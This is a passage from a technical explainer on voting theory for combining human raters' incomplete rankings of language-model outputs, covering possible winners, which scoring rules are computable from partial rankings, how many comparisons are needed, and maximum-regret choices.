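Possible winners are easy to compute under Borda if every rater is missing the same outputs. Suppose raters have fully ranked one set of outputs and the developer then adds some from a newer model. A new output is always a possible winner, since it could come first in every ranking. For an old output, the best completion puts all the new ones directly below it in every ranking. This maximizes its lead over each rival ranked below it and adds nothing to the lead of any rival ranked above it, so the old output is a possible winner exactly when it wins under this completion.

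Xia and Conitzer list results by several research groups on the possible winner problem with late arrivals. The problem is in P for Bucklin as well as Borda, but NP-complete for Copeland and maximin. Since late arrivals produce partial chains, the problem is also NP-complete for Copeland and maximin with partial chains in general.

### When the difficulty matters in practice

All these results concern what happens as the number of outputs grows. If that number is fixed and every rater has equal weight, both problems are in P for any voting rule whose winner can be computed in polynomial time. For Borda, a program can process the raters one at a time and record only the reachable combinations of totals. Suppose 100 raters each rank three of four outputs. There are 4¹⁰⁰ completions, but no output can get more than 300 points, and three of the totals determine the fourth, so the program never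 has to store more than 301³ combinations, or about 27 million. Computing time is not a serious obstacle for InstructGPT's four to nine outputs per prompt. However, the number of combinations rises steeply with each extra output, so other methods are more practical with nine outputs and many raters.

Finding possible winners can become hard again when raters have unequal weights, as when a developer weights them by past accuracy. Xia and Conitzer note that the problem is then NP-complete for Borda, veto, Copeland, maximin and single transferable vote, even with a bounded number of outputs. The hard cases for Borda need finely graded weights, though. With small whole-number weights, there are few possible totals, and the method of recording reachable totals still works.

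When there are many outputs, the problem can be hard even if few rankings are incomplete. Baumeister and Rothe cite two independent proofs that deciding whether an output is a possible winner under Borda is NP-complete when two raters have ranked nothing and all the others have ranked everything. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (Dey, 2016) shows that, for several common rules, no efficient procedure can always shrink the data in advance to a size polynomial in the number of outputs without changing the answer, given a plausible assumption in complexity theory. Such a procedure does exist when each rater has ranked either everything or nothing.

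Large pools of outputs, such as hundreds of statements or models, are where the worst cases could arise. If each rater sees only a tiny part of the pool, however, a simple argument settles most Borda cases. Let each of n raters rank at most t outputs, and place the output under test, c, as high as possible in every ranking. Only the outputs that a rater ranked above c are then ahead of it, and there are at most t − 1 of those. If k raters ranked some rival above c, the rival gains at most t − 1 points on c from each of them and loses at least one point to c with everyone else. Its lead over c is therefore at most

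$$k(t-1)-(n-k)=kt-n$$

If each rater ranks t outputs, an output c is a possible winner whenever no single rival ranks above it for more than 1/t of the raters. With four outputs per rater, the limit is a quarter of the raters. If those four are drawn at random from 1,000, only about one rater in 83,000 would see any given pair, so practically every output meets the condition. The same sparseness rules out a necessary winner under Borda. Both questions then have quick but uninformative answers. Hard cases are more likely when there are many outputs and raters have ranked a large share of them.

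### Solvers

Chakraborty and colleagues built a solver for such cases. It expresses the question as an integer program, a set of linear conditions on whole-number variables, for which good commercial software exists. The program has one yes-or-no variable for each combination of rater, output and position, or m²n in total. The running example needs 48 variables, and 25 outputs with 10,000 raters need 6.25 million. The researchers found that these programs were often too large to load and too slow to solve, so they use them only as a last resort.

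The method first applies the shortcuts that settled the running example under Borda. For each candidate still undecided, it tries to build a completion in which that candidate wins, one ranking at a time. In each ranking, it puts the candidate in the lowest place that still earns its maximum points, which is what makes E a possible winner in Kenig's example. Only candidates still undecided after this step go to the integer program.

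The main tests used 25 candidates and between 10 and 10,000 simulated voters, with a limit of 2,000 seconds per dataset. Under 2-approval, 13 of the 75 datasets needed the integer program, and all 13 finished in under 148 seconds. Under Borda, nine needed it, and six of those ran out of time. The 66 that didn't need it finished in under 53 seconds, half of them in about 2.5 seconds or less. In another test with 10 candidates and 100 voters, the method avoided the integer program in 91.62% of 10,000 simulated datasets.

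All nine of the difficult Borda datasets had irregular patterns of missing comparisons, and none consisted of partial chains. This is encouraging for rater data, although the simulated voters ranked an average of 13 or 14 of the 25 candidates, a much larger share than raters usually see of a big pool. Under plurality, where the flow method applies, most datasets took less than half a second.

### Counting completions

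A possible winner may win in most completions or in only a few. In the example, A wins alone under Borda in 45 of the 64 completions, B wins alone in 13, and they tie in the other six. If all completions are equally likely, dividing these counts by 64 gives the probability of each outcome.

Counting solutions exactly is harder than deciding whether one exists. The class *#P* contains problems that ask how many solutions there are, and a problem is *#P-hard* if an efficient way to solve it would give an efficient way to solve every problem in #P. Xia and Conitzer cite a proof by Hazon and colleagues that computing an output's chance of winning, given a probability distribution over each voter's rankings, is #P-hard for plurality, Borda and Copeland when the number of outputs can grow. This is true of plurality even though finding its possible winners is easy. With a fixed number of outputs,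 the calculation again takes polynomial time.

An estimate takes much less computation. A developer can fill in the missing outputs at random, find the winner and repeat. A thousand repetitions usually give an output's share of wins to within about three percentage points, whatever the number of outputs. They will probably miss a possible winner that wins in only one completion in a million.

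## Which voting rules can be computed when no rater ranks every output?

Filling in a rater's missing outputs at random gives useful estimates only if the guesses resemble what the rater would have said. Comparisons from many other raters are a better basis for those guesses. If 90% of a large random group preferred A to B, most people who never compared the two would probably prefer A as well. This raises the question of what a developer could learn from unlimited raters who each rank at most t of the m outputs.

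### The query model

*Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) describes a population by the share of people who hold each full ranking. The developer cannot see these shares directly but can make *queries*. In each query, the developer picks a set of at most t outputs and learns the exact share of the population that ranks them in each possible order. A query about three outputs returns six shares, and the developer can use earlier answers to choose the next set. Real developers can only estimate the shares by showing each set to many randomly chosen raters, so anything impossible in this model is also impossible for them.

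The model assumes that everyone has a full ranking that stays the same whichever outputs they see. Sibony, Clémençon and Jakubowicz call this the consistency assumption in *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings* (2016). Estimating the shares from raters also requires that the set of outputs each rater sees be independent of that rater's preferences. Sibony and colleagues consider this independence unrealistic when people choose which items to rank, but it is reasonable when software picks the outputs.

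Even knowing exactly how a population ranks every small set of outputs does not generally determine how it ranks all of them. Four outputs have 24 full rankings, so it takes 23 numbers to describe how a population divides among them (the last share follows from the rest). By Sibony and colleagues' way of counting, pairwise comparisons determine six of these numbers, one per pair. Rankings of three outputs determine eight more, and the other nine affect only full rankings. With nine outputs there are 362,879 numbers, and rankings of four outputs determine 1,338 of them. A developer can still compute a voting rule's winner if it does not depend on the undetermined numbers.

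### Populations that look the same in pairs

Plurality fails this test with just three outputs. In each population below, half of the people hold one ranking and half hold the other.

| Population | Rankings | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≻ b ≻ c and c ≻ b ≻ a | a 50%, c 50% |
| 2 | b ≻ a ≻ c and c ≻ a ≻ b | b 50%, c 50% |
| 3 | a ≻ c ≻ b and b ≻ c ≻ a | a 50%, b 50% |

Each population consists of a ranking and its reverse, so raters split 50–50 on every pair. Pairwise queries therefore can't distinguish population 1, where nobody puts b first, from population 2, where nobody puts a first. Always answering "c" would be correct in both, since c ties for first place, but it would be wrong in population 3.

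Mixing two of the populations in equal parts removes the ties. In a mix of 1 and 3, output a wins with half of the first places, while b and c get a quarter each. Likewise, b wins in a mix of 2 and 3, and c wins in a mix of 1 and 2. Every pair still splits 50–50 in all three mixes, so any procedure, even a randomized one, must treat the mixes alike. Its chances of picking a, b and c add up to at most one, so it picks at least one of them with probability at most a third, which is no better than a blind guess in the mix where that output wins.

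### From three outputs to any number

Halpern and colleagues extend the example with a construction that depends on whether a number is odd or even. It singles out two outputs, a and b, and generates each person's ranking as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each of the other m − 2 outputs to decide whether it goes above or below a and b.
2. Shuffle the outputs above, and separately shuffle the outputs below.
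3. Put a and b next to each other in between, with a ahead if the number of outputs above them is even and b ahead if it is odd.

A companion population follows the same steps with a and b swapped. With three outputs, these are populations 1 and 2.

Now suppose one output is hidden from the raters. If it is a or b, their rankings cannot show which of the two was ahead, and everything else is the same in both populations. If it is one of the others, a coin toss decided whether it belongs above a and b, so the visible outputs do not reveal whether the full number above is odd or even, and a is ahead of b half the time in both populations. The two populations therefore give identical answers to every query about m − 1 outputs, and so to every smaller query. Yet in the original population a comes first with probability 1/2^(m−2), when all the coins land on "below", and b never comes first. In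 the companion population, b comes first with that probability and a never does.

Mixing relabelled copies of these populations gives m populations with identical answers, each with a different plurality winner. So if each rater sees fewer than m outputs, no procedure can guarantee more than a 1/m chance of finding the plurality winner, however many queries it makes.

This reverses the order of difficulty in the previous section, where plurality was among the easiest rules and Borda among the hard ones. More computation cannot recover first places that nobody recorded. The obstacle is how many outputs each rater sees, not how many they rank, because a rater who reads all m outputs and names one favourite provides enough information to compute plurality. That is feasible with InstructGPT's four to nine outputs, but not with hundreds.

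The 1/m limit describes the worst case, and lopsided pairwise comparisons can still identify the plurality winner. Suppose 85% of people prefer A to B, 85% prefer A to C and 85% prefer A to D. Anyone who does not rank A first must prefer at least one of the others to it. That is at most 45% of people, so A wins. Pairwise comparisons are much less informative when opinion is evenly divided. If half the population holds one ranking and half holds its exact reverse, every pair splits 50–50, however many outputs there are. Yet the outputs at the two ends of the ranking are each the favourite of half the people, and those in between are nobody's favourite.

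### Which scoring rules are computable

Borda needs only pairwise comparisons because an output earns one point for each output a rater ranks below it. Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, generalized this idea. Each rater ranks a random set of t outputs, and an output earns w₁ points for coming first in the set, w₂ for coming second, and so on. Dividing each output's total by the number of raters who ranked it keeps outputs shown more often from gaining an advantage.

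An output in place j of someone's full ranking comes k-th in this many of the possible sets:

$$\binom{j-1}{k-1}\binom{m-j}{t-k}$$

An output in place j of a rater's full ranking of m outputs comes k-th in a set of t outputs if the set also includes k − 1 of the j − 1 outputs above it and t − k of the m − j outputs below it. Multiplying the number of such sets by w_k, the points for coming k-th, and adding up over k gives the points that place j earns in effect. Every choice of w₁ to w_t therefore produces a scoring rule on full rankings, which the developer can compute without seeing a full ranking.

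Halpern and colleagues proved that no other scoring rules are computable from rankings of t outputs. They built the odd-or-even construction from t + 1 outputs and inserted it at each possible position in a fixed ranking of the remaining outputs. This gives m − t pairs of populations that cannot be distinguished using rankings of t outputs. A rule outside the family gives a and b different scores in at least one of these pairs, so the 1/m limit applies to it too.

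The count above is a polynomial in j of degree t − 1, and weighted sums of the counts for k = 1 to t give every polynomial of degree t − 1 or less. A scoring rule is therefore computable from rankings of t outputs exactly when some polynomial of degree at most t − 1 gives its points for every place. With t = 2, the points must lie on a straight line, so the only computable rules are Borda, reversed Borda, and the rule that gives every place the same points. Plurality gives zero points to m − 1 places, and a nonzero polynomial with that many zeros has degree at least m − 1, so plurality requires t = m.

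| Rule | Points with four outputs | Outputs each rater must see |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2 |
| First places in sets of three | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3 |
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 2-approval | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Veto | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 |

With more outputs, plurality, veto and k-approval still require raters to see all of them.

When developers show raters random sets of a few outputs and ask only for the best one, counting the favourites also gives points to outputs that a rater would rank second or lower overall, unlike a plurality vote. With nine outputs in sets of four, a rater's first to ninth places receive 56, 35, 20, 10, 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0 points, so second place is worth 63% as much as first. Larger sets give the top places a larger share of the points, but the rule becomes plurality only when each set contains all nine outputs.

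A single hidden output matters less as the number of outputs, m, grows. Suppose any ranking of m − 1 outputs is as common in one population as in another. The differences between the populations in how often an output takes each place then sum to zero when weighted by any polynomial in the place of degree up to m − 2, so they must be proportional to binomial coefficients with alternating signs (+1, −3, +3, −1 for four outputs). The output's share of first places can therefore differ by at most 1/2^(m−2), and the odd-or-even construction reaches this limit. The limit is 25 percentage points with four outputs but less than one point with nine. If each rater ranks eight of nine outputs, the plurality winner is in doubt only when the contest is very close.

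### Single transferable vote

Single transferable vote has the same 1/m limit as plurality, because it uses first-place counts to decide which output to drop. For example, suppose 90% of the population is split equally among the rankings a ≻ c ≻ b, b ≻ a ≻ c and c ≻ b ≻ a, and the other 10% comes from population 1, 2 or 3 above.

| Source of the other 10% | First places for a, b, c | Dropped first | Final |
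|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 35%, 30%, 35% | b | a beats c, 65–35 |
| Population 2 | 30%, 35%, 35% | a | c beats b, 65–35 |
| Population 3 | 35%, 35%, 30% | c | b beats a, 65–35 |

Pairwise queries return the same answers in all three rows, but each row has a different winner, and the winner in the final row leads by a wide margin.

The general proof by Halpern and colleagues uses a similar chain of eliminations. They arrange the outputs in a circle so that nearly every rater who ranks one output first ranks the next one in the circle last. A small group of raters determines which output is eliminated first, but rankings that each cover fewer than m outputs don't reveal this group's first choices. The next output in the circle then gets almost none of the transferred votes and is eliminated too, and so on until one is left.

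### Rules that need only pairs

Many other rules, including Copeland and maximin, depend only on *margins*, the number of people who prefer one output to another minus the number who prefer the reverse. The *Kemeny* rule chooses the ranking that minimises the total of the margins it contradicts, while the *Slater* rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest majorities. *p-orderings* (2025) places these two in a single family with ranked pairs. Borda also depends only on margins, because a centred version of the Borda score, which is zero for an average output, is the sum of an output's margins against all its rivals. According to *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026), this centred score orders the outputs exactly as the ordinary Borda count does.

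All of these rules can be computed from pairwise data, but they can elect different winners. For the 23 voters in the earlier table, Borda elects Z and maximin elects Y from the same margins. Needing only pairwise data also does not make a rule easy to compute. Copeland and ranked pairs need only that data here, but they had no fast test for a necessary winner in the previous section.

### How many queries a rule needs

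Finding a Condorcet winner takes few queries. The developer can hold a knockout tournament, in which the majority's choice in each pair advances, and then compare the champion with every output it has not yet met. If the champion loses any of these comparisons, there is no Condorcet winner. Dey (2016), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, cites a proof that, for m outputs, 2m − ⌊log₂ m⌋ − 2 queries are always enough and sometimes necessary. For 100 outputs, that is 192 queries, out of 4,950 possible pairs.

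Copeland's rule can require the results of all 4,950 contests. Dey considers a case in which every output beats exactly half of its rivals, so all the outputs tie for first place. Reversing any one result knocks that contest's former winner out of the tie, so a developer who skips even one contest could be wrong about which outputs win. Slater's rule can also require every result. The developer needs far fewer queries if a small group of outputs beats every output outside it, because the developer can then concentrate on that group.

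For scoring rules, the number of queries needed depends on t\*, the smallest ranking size from which the rule can be computed. Halpern and colleagues show that a procedure that makes no random choices must, in the worst case, include every set of t\* outputs in at least one query. If it misses a set, the odd-or-even construction can make the winner depend on how raters rank that set, while every query the procedure makes returns an even split among all possible orders. These even splits don't indicate which set was missed, so choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help.

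There are roughly m^t\*/t\*! sets of t\* outputs, which is where the exponent comes from. A query about t outputs covers only a fixed number of them, so the developer needs at least

$$\binom{m}{t^*}\bigg/\binom{t}{t^*}$$

queries. With 100 outputs and raters who rank four at a time, this is 825 queries for Borda, 40,425 for a rule with t\* = 3 and 3,921,225 for one with t\* = 4. Doubling the number of outputs multiplies these figures by about 4, 8 and 16. Each query also stands for a whole group of raters, large enough to give accurate shares.

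The three raters in the running example saw {A, B, C}, {A, C, D} and {A, B, D}, which together include all six pairs. If the whole population had ranked each of these sets, the developer could compute the Borda winner. Any two sets of three would miss at least one pair. The rule that counts first places in sets of three would also need rankings of {B, C, D}.

Random choices offer only limited help. Halpern and colleagues show that a procedure that queries half of the pairs among 100 outputs has at most a 51% chance of finding the Borda winner in the worst case. For three outputs, they show that the best guaranteed chance is one in three after one pairwise query, which is no better than guessing, and one in two after two queries. The developer can guarantee a one-in-two chance by picking an output at random and comparing it with both of the others, which reveals its Borda score. If the score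 is above average, the developer chooses that output, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random.

### What pairwise data rule out

A developer who collects only pairwise comparisons cannot later use plurality, veto, k-approval or single transferable vote. The comparisons also don't show whether an output is a compromise or divides people. In population 1, b is everyone's second choice, while in population 2, half the people like b best and half like it least. A developer might well want to treat these cases differently, but cannot tell them apart because both populations produce the same comparisons.

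Rankings of three outputs are enough to measure this kind of division, however many outputs there are. Rankings of two determine an output's average place in people's full rankings, because place is a polynomial of degree one. Rankings of three also determine the average of the squared place. The two averages give the variance, which measures how much people disagree about where the output belongs.

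No method based on pairwise comparisons can produce each output as often as people rank it first, which also rules out one natural way of sharing influence. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that populations with different first choices can give the same comparisons. The paper's method works out which shares of first choices fit the comparisons and uses them to set the output probabilities, with a weaker guarantee of proportionality.

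Collecting longer rankings does not make more voting rules computable if training splits the rankings into pairs. InstructGPT raters' first choices were recorded, but the reward model was trained on pairs, and two sets of rankings with the same pairwise totals give the same loss even if their first choices differ. The developer can still choose among the rules that can be computed from pairs. *Differential Voting* (2026) presents loss functions that correspond to different classical voting rules when applied to the same comparisons.

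## How many raters are needed for a good approximation?

The query model in the previous section gives the developer exact shares, which no finite group of raters can supply. Bentert and Skowron asked how close a developer can come to the winner's score with a limited number of raters who each rank t of the m outputs. They compared two designs. In one, each rater ranks t outputs chosen at random. In the other, each rater looks at all the outputs and ranks only their top t. Bentert and Skowron judged a choice by its *approximation ratio*, which is the chosen output's score divided by the winner's, with both computed from everyone's full rankings.

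Raters produce equally long rankings in both designs, but the amount they read differs. To name the best two of 50 outputs, a rater has to read all 50, which is as much reading as comparing 25 random pairs.

### Estimating scores from random subsets

The first design uses the method from the previous section, which averages an output's points from the random sets over the raters who saw it. For Borda, an output's points are the share of the other outputs in the set that it beats, so the outputs in a set of three get 1, ½ and 0. Multiplying the average by n(m − 1) puts it on the usual Borda scale. The developer then chooses the output with the highest estimate.

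With random pairs, these estimates are unbiased. If a rater would place b outputs below c, then c earns b Borda points from that rater and beats a random rival with probability b/(m − 1). The raters who see c are a random sample of all raters, so the share of comparisons that c wins is, on average, its Borda total divided by n(m − 1).

In the running example, all three raters saw A, and two saw each of the other outputs. A receives 2.5 points and B receives 1.5. Dividing by the number of raters who saw each output gives 0.83 and 0.75, and multiplying by 9 gives estimated Borda totals of 7.5 for A and 6.75 for B. The estimates for C and D are 2.25 and 0.

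The number of points given for each place matters less if raters follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under this model and with enough data, any set of points that decreases from first place to last puts the outputs in the same order. When raters truly disagree, different points can produce different winners.

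Rankings of random subsets can also closely approximate some rules that cannot be computed from them exactly. The *harmonic rule* gives 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third, and so on. With 50 outputs, Bentert and Skowron found a computable rule whose points are within 0.15 of the harmonic rule's at every place if raters rank five outputs, within 0.03 if they rank ten, and within 0.0003 if they rank 20. Adding raters does not reduce this error, because it comes from the length of the rankings.

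### Worst cases for top-t rankings

When each rater ranks only their top t outputs, an unlisted output could be anywhere from place t + 1 to last in that rater's full ranking. Bentert and Skowron's method computes the lowest and highest score each output could have, and chooses the output with the best guaranteed approximation ratio.

For Borda, this guarantee is close to t/m. If t is small, each listed output gets nearly m points, so the total across n lists is about nmt. At least one of the m outputs must therefore get about nt points or more, and no output can get more than nm. With 50 outputs, the exact guarantee is 4% of the winner's score for lists of two, 11% for lists of five and 17% for lists of eight.

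These percentages sound worse than they are. The guarantees are low because they allow the missing rankings to be the worst possible ones for whichever output the developer chose. Even a developer who ignored the raters and picked an output at random would get at least half of the winner's score on average, since Borda points average (m − 1)/2 per output and cannot exceed m − 1.

The method can even choose an output that cannot win. Suppose a rule gives 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0 points, and four raters rank only their top two outputs, as B ≻ A, C ≻ A, D ≻ A and E ≻ A. A has exactly 4 points, and each of the others has between 3 and 6. The method chooses A because A is guaranteed two thirds of the winner's score, while any other output is guaranteed only half. But A cannot win, because at least two of the others have 5 or more points in every completion.

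For maximin, Bentert and Skowron prove that no deterministic method based on top-t lists can guarantee a ratio better than 1/(m − t). A cycle of lists shows why:

| Rater | Top two | A possible full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ≻ B | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D |
| 2 | B ≻ C | B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ D |
| 3 | C ≻ D | C ≻ D ≻ A ≻ B |
| 4 | D ≻ A | D ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C |

Each output comes first on one list and second on another, so the lists give no reason to prefer one output over another. Suppose the developer chooses B. In the full rankings shown, only rater 2 prefers B to A, so B's maximin score is 1. At least two raters prefer A to each of the other outputs, so A's score is 2. If the developer chooses another output instead, rotating the letters in these rankings gives an equally bad result.

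The example extends to m outputs and m raters, each of whom lists t neighbouring outputs in the circle. Every rater who omits the output just before the chosen one ranks it directly after the outputs they list. The chosen output then scores 1, while its predecessor scores m − t. With 50 outputs and lists of eight, the scores are 1 and 42. Bentert and Skowron's method guarantees at least 1/(m − t/2) of the best score, or 1/46 here, so little improvement on this guarantee is possible. If raters from a large population with the rankings in the table compared random pairs of outputs, their answers would show that people prefer A to B by three to one.

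Borda can need fewer answers when some raters rank more outputs than others. When Shah and Yu ask raters for one favourite at a time, they stop asking a rater who has already ranked every output that might still win. For Borda, one of their procedures needs at most on the order of √m times as many answers as the smallest set of answers that would settle the result. For maximin and every other rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, they prove that this factor grows in proportion to m in the worst case.

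### Simulated raters

Worst cases say little about typical raters, so Bentert and Skowron also ran simulations. They used 50 outputs, between 10 and 1,000 raters, and rankings of two, five or eight outputs, with 500 runs for each setting. The published version reports three models of preferences:

- *Impartial culture*: every full ranking is equally likely, so raters have nothing in common.
- *One-dimensional*: raters and outputs have random positions on a line, and raters prefer outputs closer to them.
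- *Mixture of Mallows models*: there are three groups of raters, each with its own reference ranking, and the members' rankings vary randomly around it.

For Borda, random subsets did much better than lists of top choices in the one-dimensional and Mallows models, and a few hundred raters who each compared a single pair were usually enough for a high approximation ratio. One likely reason is that the Borda winner on a line tends to be near the centre, but raters at the ends list only outputs near themselves. Random pairs show that these raters prefer the centre to the far end, which their lists leave out.

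Top-t lists did better under impartial culture. All outputs are about equally popular in this model, so the main difficulty is noise, and each list gives some information about all 50 outputs. This result has little practical importance, because with 1,000 raters even an output chosen at random would average about 96% of the winner's Borda score.

For maximin, top-t lists usually did better than random subsets, although they did much worse in the one-dimensional model. Random subsets gave consistently good results only with about 1,000 raters who each ranked eight outputs. Bentert and Skowron's general conclusion that random subsets are usually better therefore fits their Borda results more closely than their maximin results.

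Maximin needs larger subsets because it depends on an output's worst pairwise contest, so the developer has to estimate each contest separately, while Borda needs only an output's average over all its contests. A rater who ranks t of the m outputs sees a particular output with probability t/m, but a particular pair with probability t(t − 1)/(m(m − 1)). The table gives the expected number of raters who see a particular output or pair when there are 50 outputs and 1,000 raters.

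| Outputs each rater ranks | Raters who see a given output | Raters who see a given pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 160 | 22.9 |

When raters compare random pairs of outputs, many pairs get only one vote. An output that loses the only vote against any one rival gets an estimated maximin score of zero, however well it does against the others. Even an output that 80% of people prefer to each of its rivals would get a zero about 98% of the time, so the estimates could hardly distinguish it from the others.

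Software can save comparisons by choosing each pair based on earlier answers, but this too seems to help Borda more. According to *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015), the number of comparisons needed to find the Borda winner grows roughly in proportion to m if every other output trails by a fixed margin. The best bounds then known for finding a Condorcet winner grew at least as fast as m².

### How many comparisons per output?

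A high approximation ratio doesn't mean that the method finds the true winner. If two outputs are almost equally popular, as Bentert and Skowron note, their method picks either with almost the same probability. To find out how many raters would give accurate scores, they prove that the chance of misestimating an output's score by a fraction ε or more is at most

$$2\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon^2\,t\,s}{6\,m\,w_1}\right)$$

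where s is the output's true score and w₁ is the number of points for coming first in a subset. They apply this to 21 outputs and random pairs, and conclude that about 72,000 raters are enough to estimate the winner's Borda score within 1% with probability 0.999.

The figure of 72,000 raters is too low, and follows from the formula only if one leaves out both the 6 and the 2 at the front. With the winner's score of 10n, the full formula gives about 479,000 raters. But that score counts first place as 20 points, while the theorem counts it as 1. On the theorem's scale the score is n/2, and the formula gives about 9.6 million raters.

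A direct calculation gives a number in between, about 1.1 million raters for a 99.9% chance that the estimate is within 1%. With 72,000 raters, each output takes part in about 6,860 comparisons. If it wins half of them, the standard error of its win rate is 0.6 percentage points, more than the permitted 0.5, and the estimate would be within 1% only about 60% of the time.

Few developers need that much precision. *Hoeffding's inequality* gives a simple estimate for looser targets. If an output takes part in N independent comparisons, each with a random rater and a random rival, then the chance that its observed win rate is off by ε or more is at most

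$$2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating one output's win rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 comparisons. To estimate the win rates of all four outputs for a prompt this accurately with the same overall confidence, each output needs about 1,015 comparisons. Each comparison counts towards two outputs, so the total is about 2,030. The output with the highest observed win rate then has a true win rate within 0.1 of the best. With 50 outputs, the total is about 38,000. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

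In some of the simulations, 1,000 comparisons sufficed, far fewer than the 38,000 that guarantee an accurate win rate for every output. The numbers differ because the simulations measured the average score of the chosen output, which can be high when several outputs are nearly as good as the winner.

No other method could do much better in general. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied ranking outputs by how many comparisons they win. If Δ is the difference in win rate between the best output and the runner-up, this method finds the best output with high probability from on the order of

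$$\frac{m\log m}{\Delta^2}$$

random comparisons. They also prove that every method needs a number of this order, even if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Assuming that model therefore doesn't remove the need for data in the hardest cases. Their result concerns the rate of growth, not the exact number: the amount they prove sufficient is about 3,000 times the amount they prove necessary. Chen and colleagues later narrowed this gap.

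Fewer raters are needed if each one ranks every output. Dey shows that, for both Borda and maximin,

$$\frac{9}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

randomly chosen full rankings are enough to find the winner with probability 1 − δ, if changing the result would require changing at least a share ε of all the rankings. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 rankings for four outputs and 3,400 for 50. The formula is the same for both rules, so maximin's greater need for raters in the simulations comes mainly from the small subsets.

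Asking raters only for their favourite output can be much less efficient than asking for full rankings if the developer wants to rank all the outputs, as reward-model training requires. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, assume that each output has a fixed underlying score and that every answer adds random noise to it. They find that with full rankings, the number of answers needed grows only logarithmically with the number of outputs. With favourites alone, the number also depends on how often raters choose the least popular output, because the answers provide almost no data about the rank of an output that is almost never chosen.

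### One to three raters per prompt

InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts, most of which had a single rater. Even with only four outputs per prompt, collecting 2,030 comparisons for each prompt would have required about 67 million comparisons in total.

The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters implies that one rater's answer matches the majority of similar raters on between 73% and 84% of pairs. If a share p of people hold the majority view on a pair, two random raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all pairs were equally controversial, 72.6% agreement would mean that p is 84%. If some pairs were unanimous and the others evenly split, p would average 73%.

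Adding a few raters helps little on the pairs that divide people most. If 60% of people prefer A to B, one rater gives the majority's answer 60% of the time, and a majority of three raters does so 65% of the time. It takes about 65 raters to reach 95%.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three annotators each. On 79.4% of them, more than one response had the support of at least two annotators. This suggests that a prompt often has several acceptable answers. But three annotators provide weak evidence about any particular response, since one that half the population accepts would get the support of at least two of them half the time.

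All these sample sizes assume that each prompt is a separate election. Reward models instead pool comparisons across prompts, and 33,000 rankings contain plenty of evidence about general tendencies, such as whether raters like longer answers. Pooling helps to the extent that raters react similarly to similar outputs. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026), which ranks language models on many tasks from sparse comparisons, makes this kind of assumption explicit by requiring the table of scores to follow a small number of underlying patterns. Its guarantee requires a sample size that includes a logarithm raised to at least the seventh power, so it offers little guidance on how many comparisons to collect.

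Some datasets have many comparisons from each person. The 3,603 annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) made a median of 67 comparisons each, but they also took part in a median of 26 conversations. These data can help show what a person tends to like, but they include few repeated judgements of the same outputs.

Repeated judgements matter if the developer wants to know how strongly people prefer one output to another. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own scores, and try to rank language models by their average score over people and tasks. One comparison per person is not always enough, however many people take part. If Δ is the smallest difference between two models' averages, a person may have to repeat the same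 comparison on the order of log(1/Δ) times. Simply averaging the fitted scores can require on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions.

One of Aiyer and Shao's methods chooses the number of repetitions at random for each person and task, and in one set of simulations it needed an average of 1 to 2.24 repetitions. Even this many may be hard to collect. They note that the January 2024 data from LM Arena, a website where users compare language models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, which is fewer than three votes per user on average across all subjects. Their analysis also assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent, but someone who judges the same two outputs twice in a row will probably remember the first answer, and the second then adds little information.

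## Should missing comparisons be guessed, averaged over or treated as the worst case?

A developer who must choose an output without the missing comparisons can assume they would turn out as badly as possible for the chosen output, give equal weight to every way of filling them in, or predict what each rater would have answered. In the running example, the first two approaches favour A, while a simple prediction puts A and B in a tie.

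### Maximum regret

Lu and Boutilier proposed choosing the output with the smallest *maximum regret*. An output's regret in a completion is the number of points by which it falls short of the winner, and its maximum regret is the largest such shortfall over all completions. Under Borda, this needs little new calculation. The test for necessary winners already gives G(w, c), the largest lead that a rival w could have over c, so the maximum regret is

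$$\text{MR}(c)=\max\left(0,\ \max_{w\neq c}G(w,c)\right)$$

| Output chosen | Rival that could lead it by most | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2 |
| B | A | 4 |
| C | A or B | 7 |
| D | A or B | 8 |

A is the cautious choice because it can fall at most 2 points short. An output with a maximum regret of zero is a necessary co-winner. Above zero, maximum regret estimates how bad a mistake choosing that output could be, which a yes-or-no test can't do.

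Considering the worst case also helps decide which comparison to request next. Lu and Boutilier's procedure takes the current choice and the rival that could beat it by the most, then selects a rater who has not ordered the two. Here that means asking rater 2 to compare A and B, and either answer would reduce the smallest maximum regret to zero. On 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the procedure identified a Borda winner with certainty after an average of 11.8 comparisons per person, against 20.6 for random questions. On 3,662 ballots from an Irish election with 12 candidates, fewer than six comparisons per voter cut the regret to 18% of its initial value.

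### Cautious choices that cannot win

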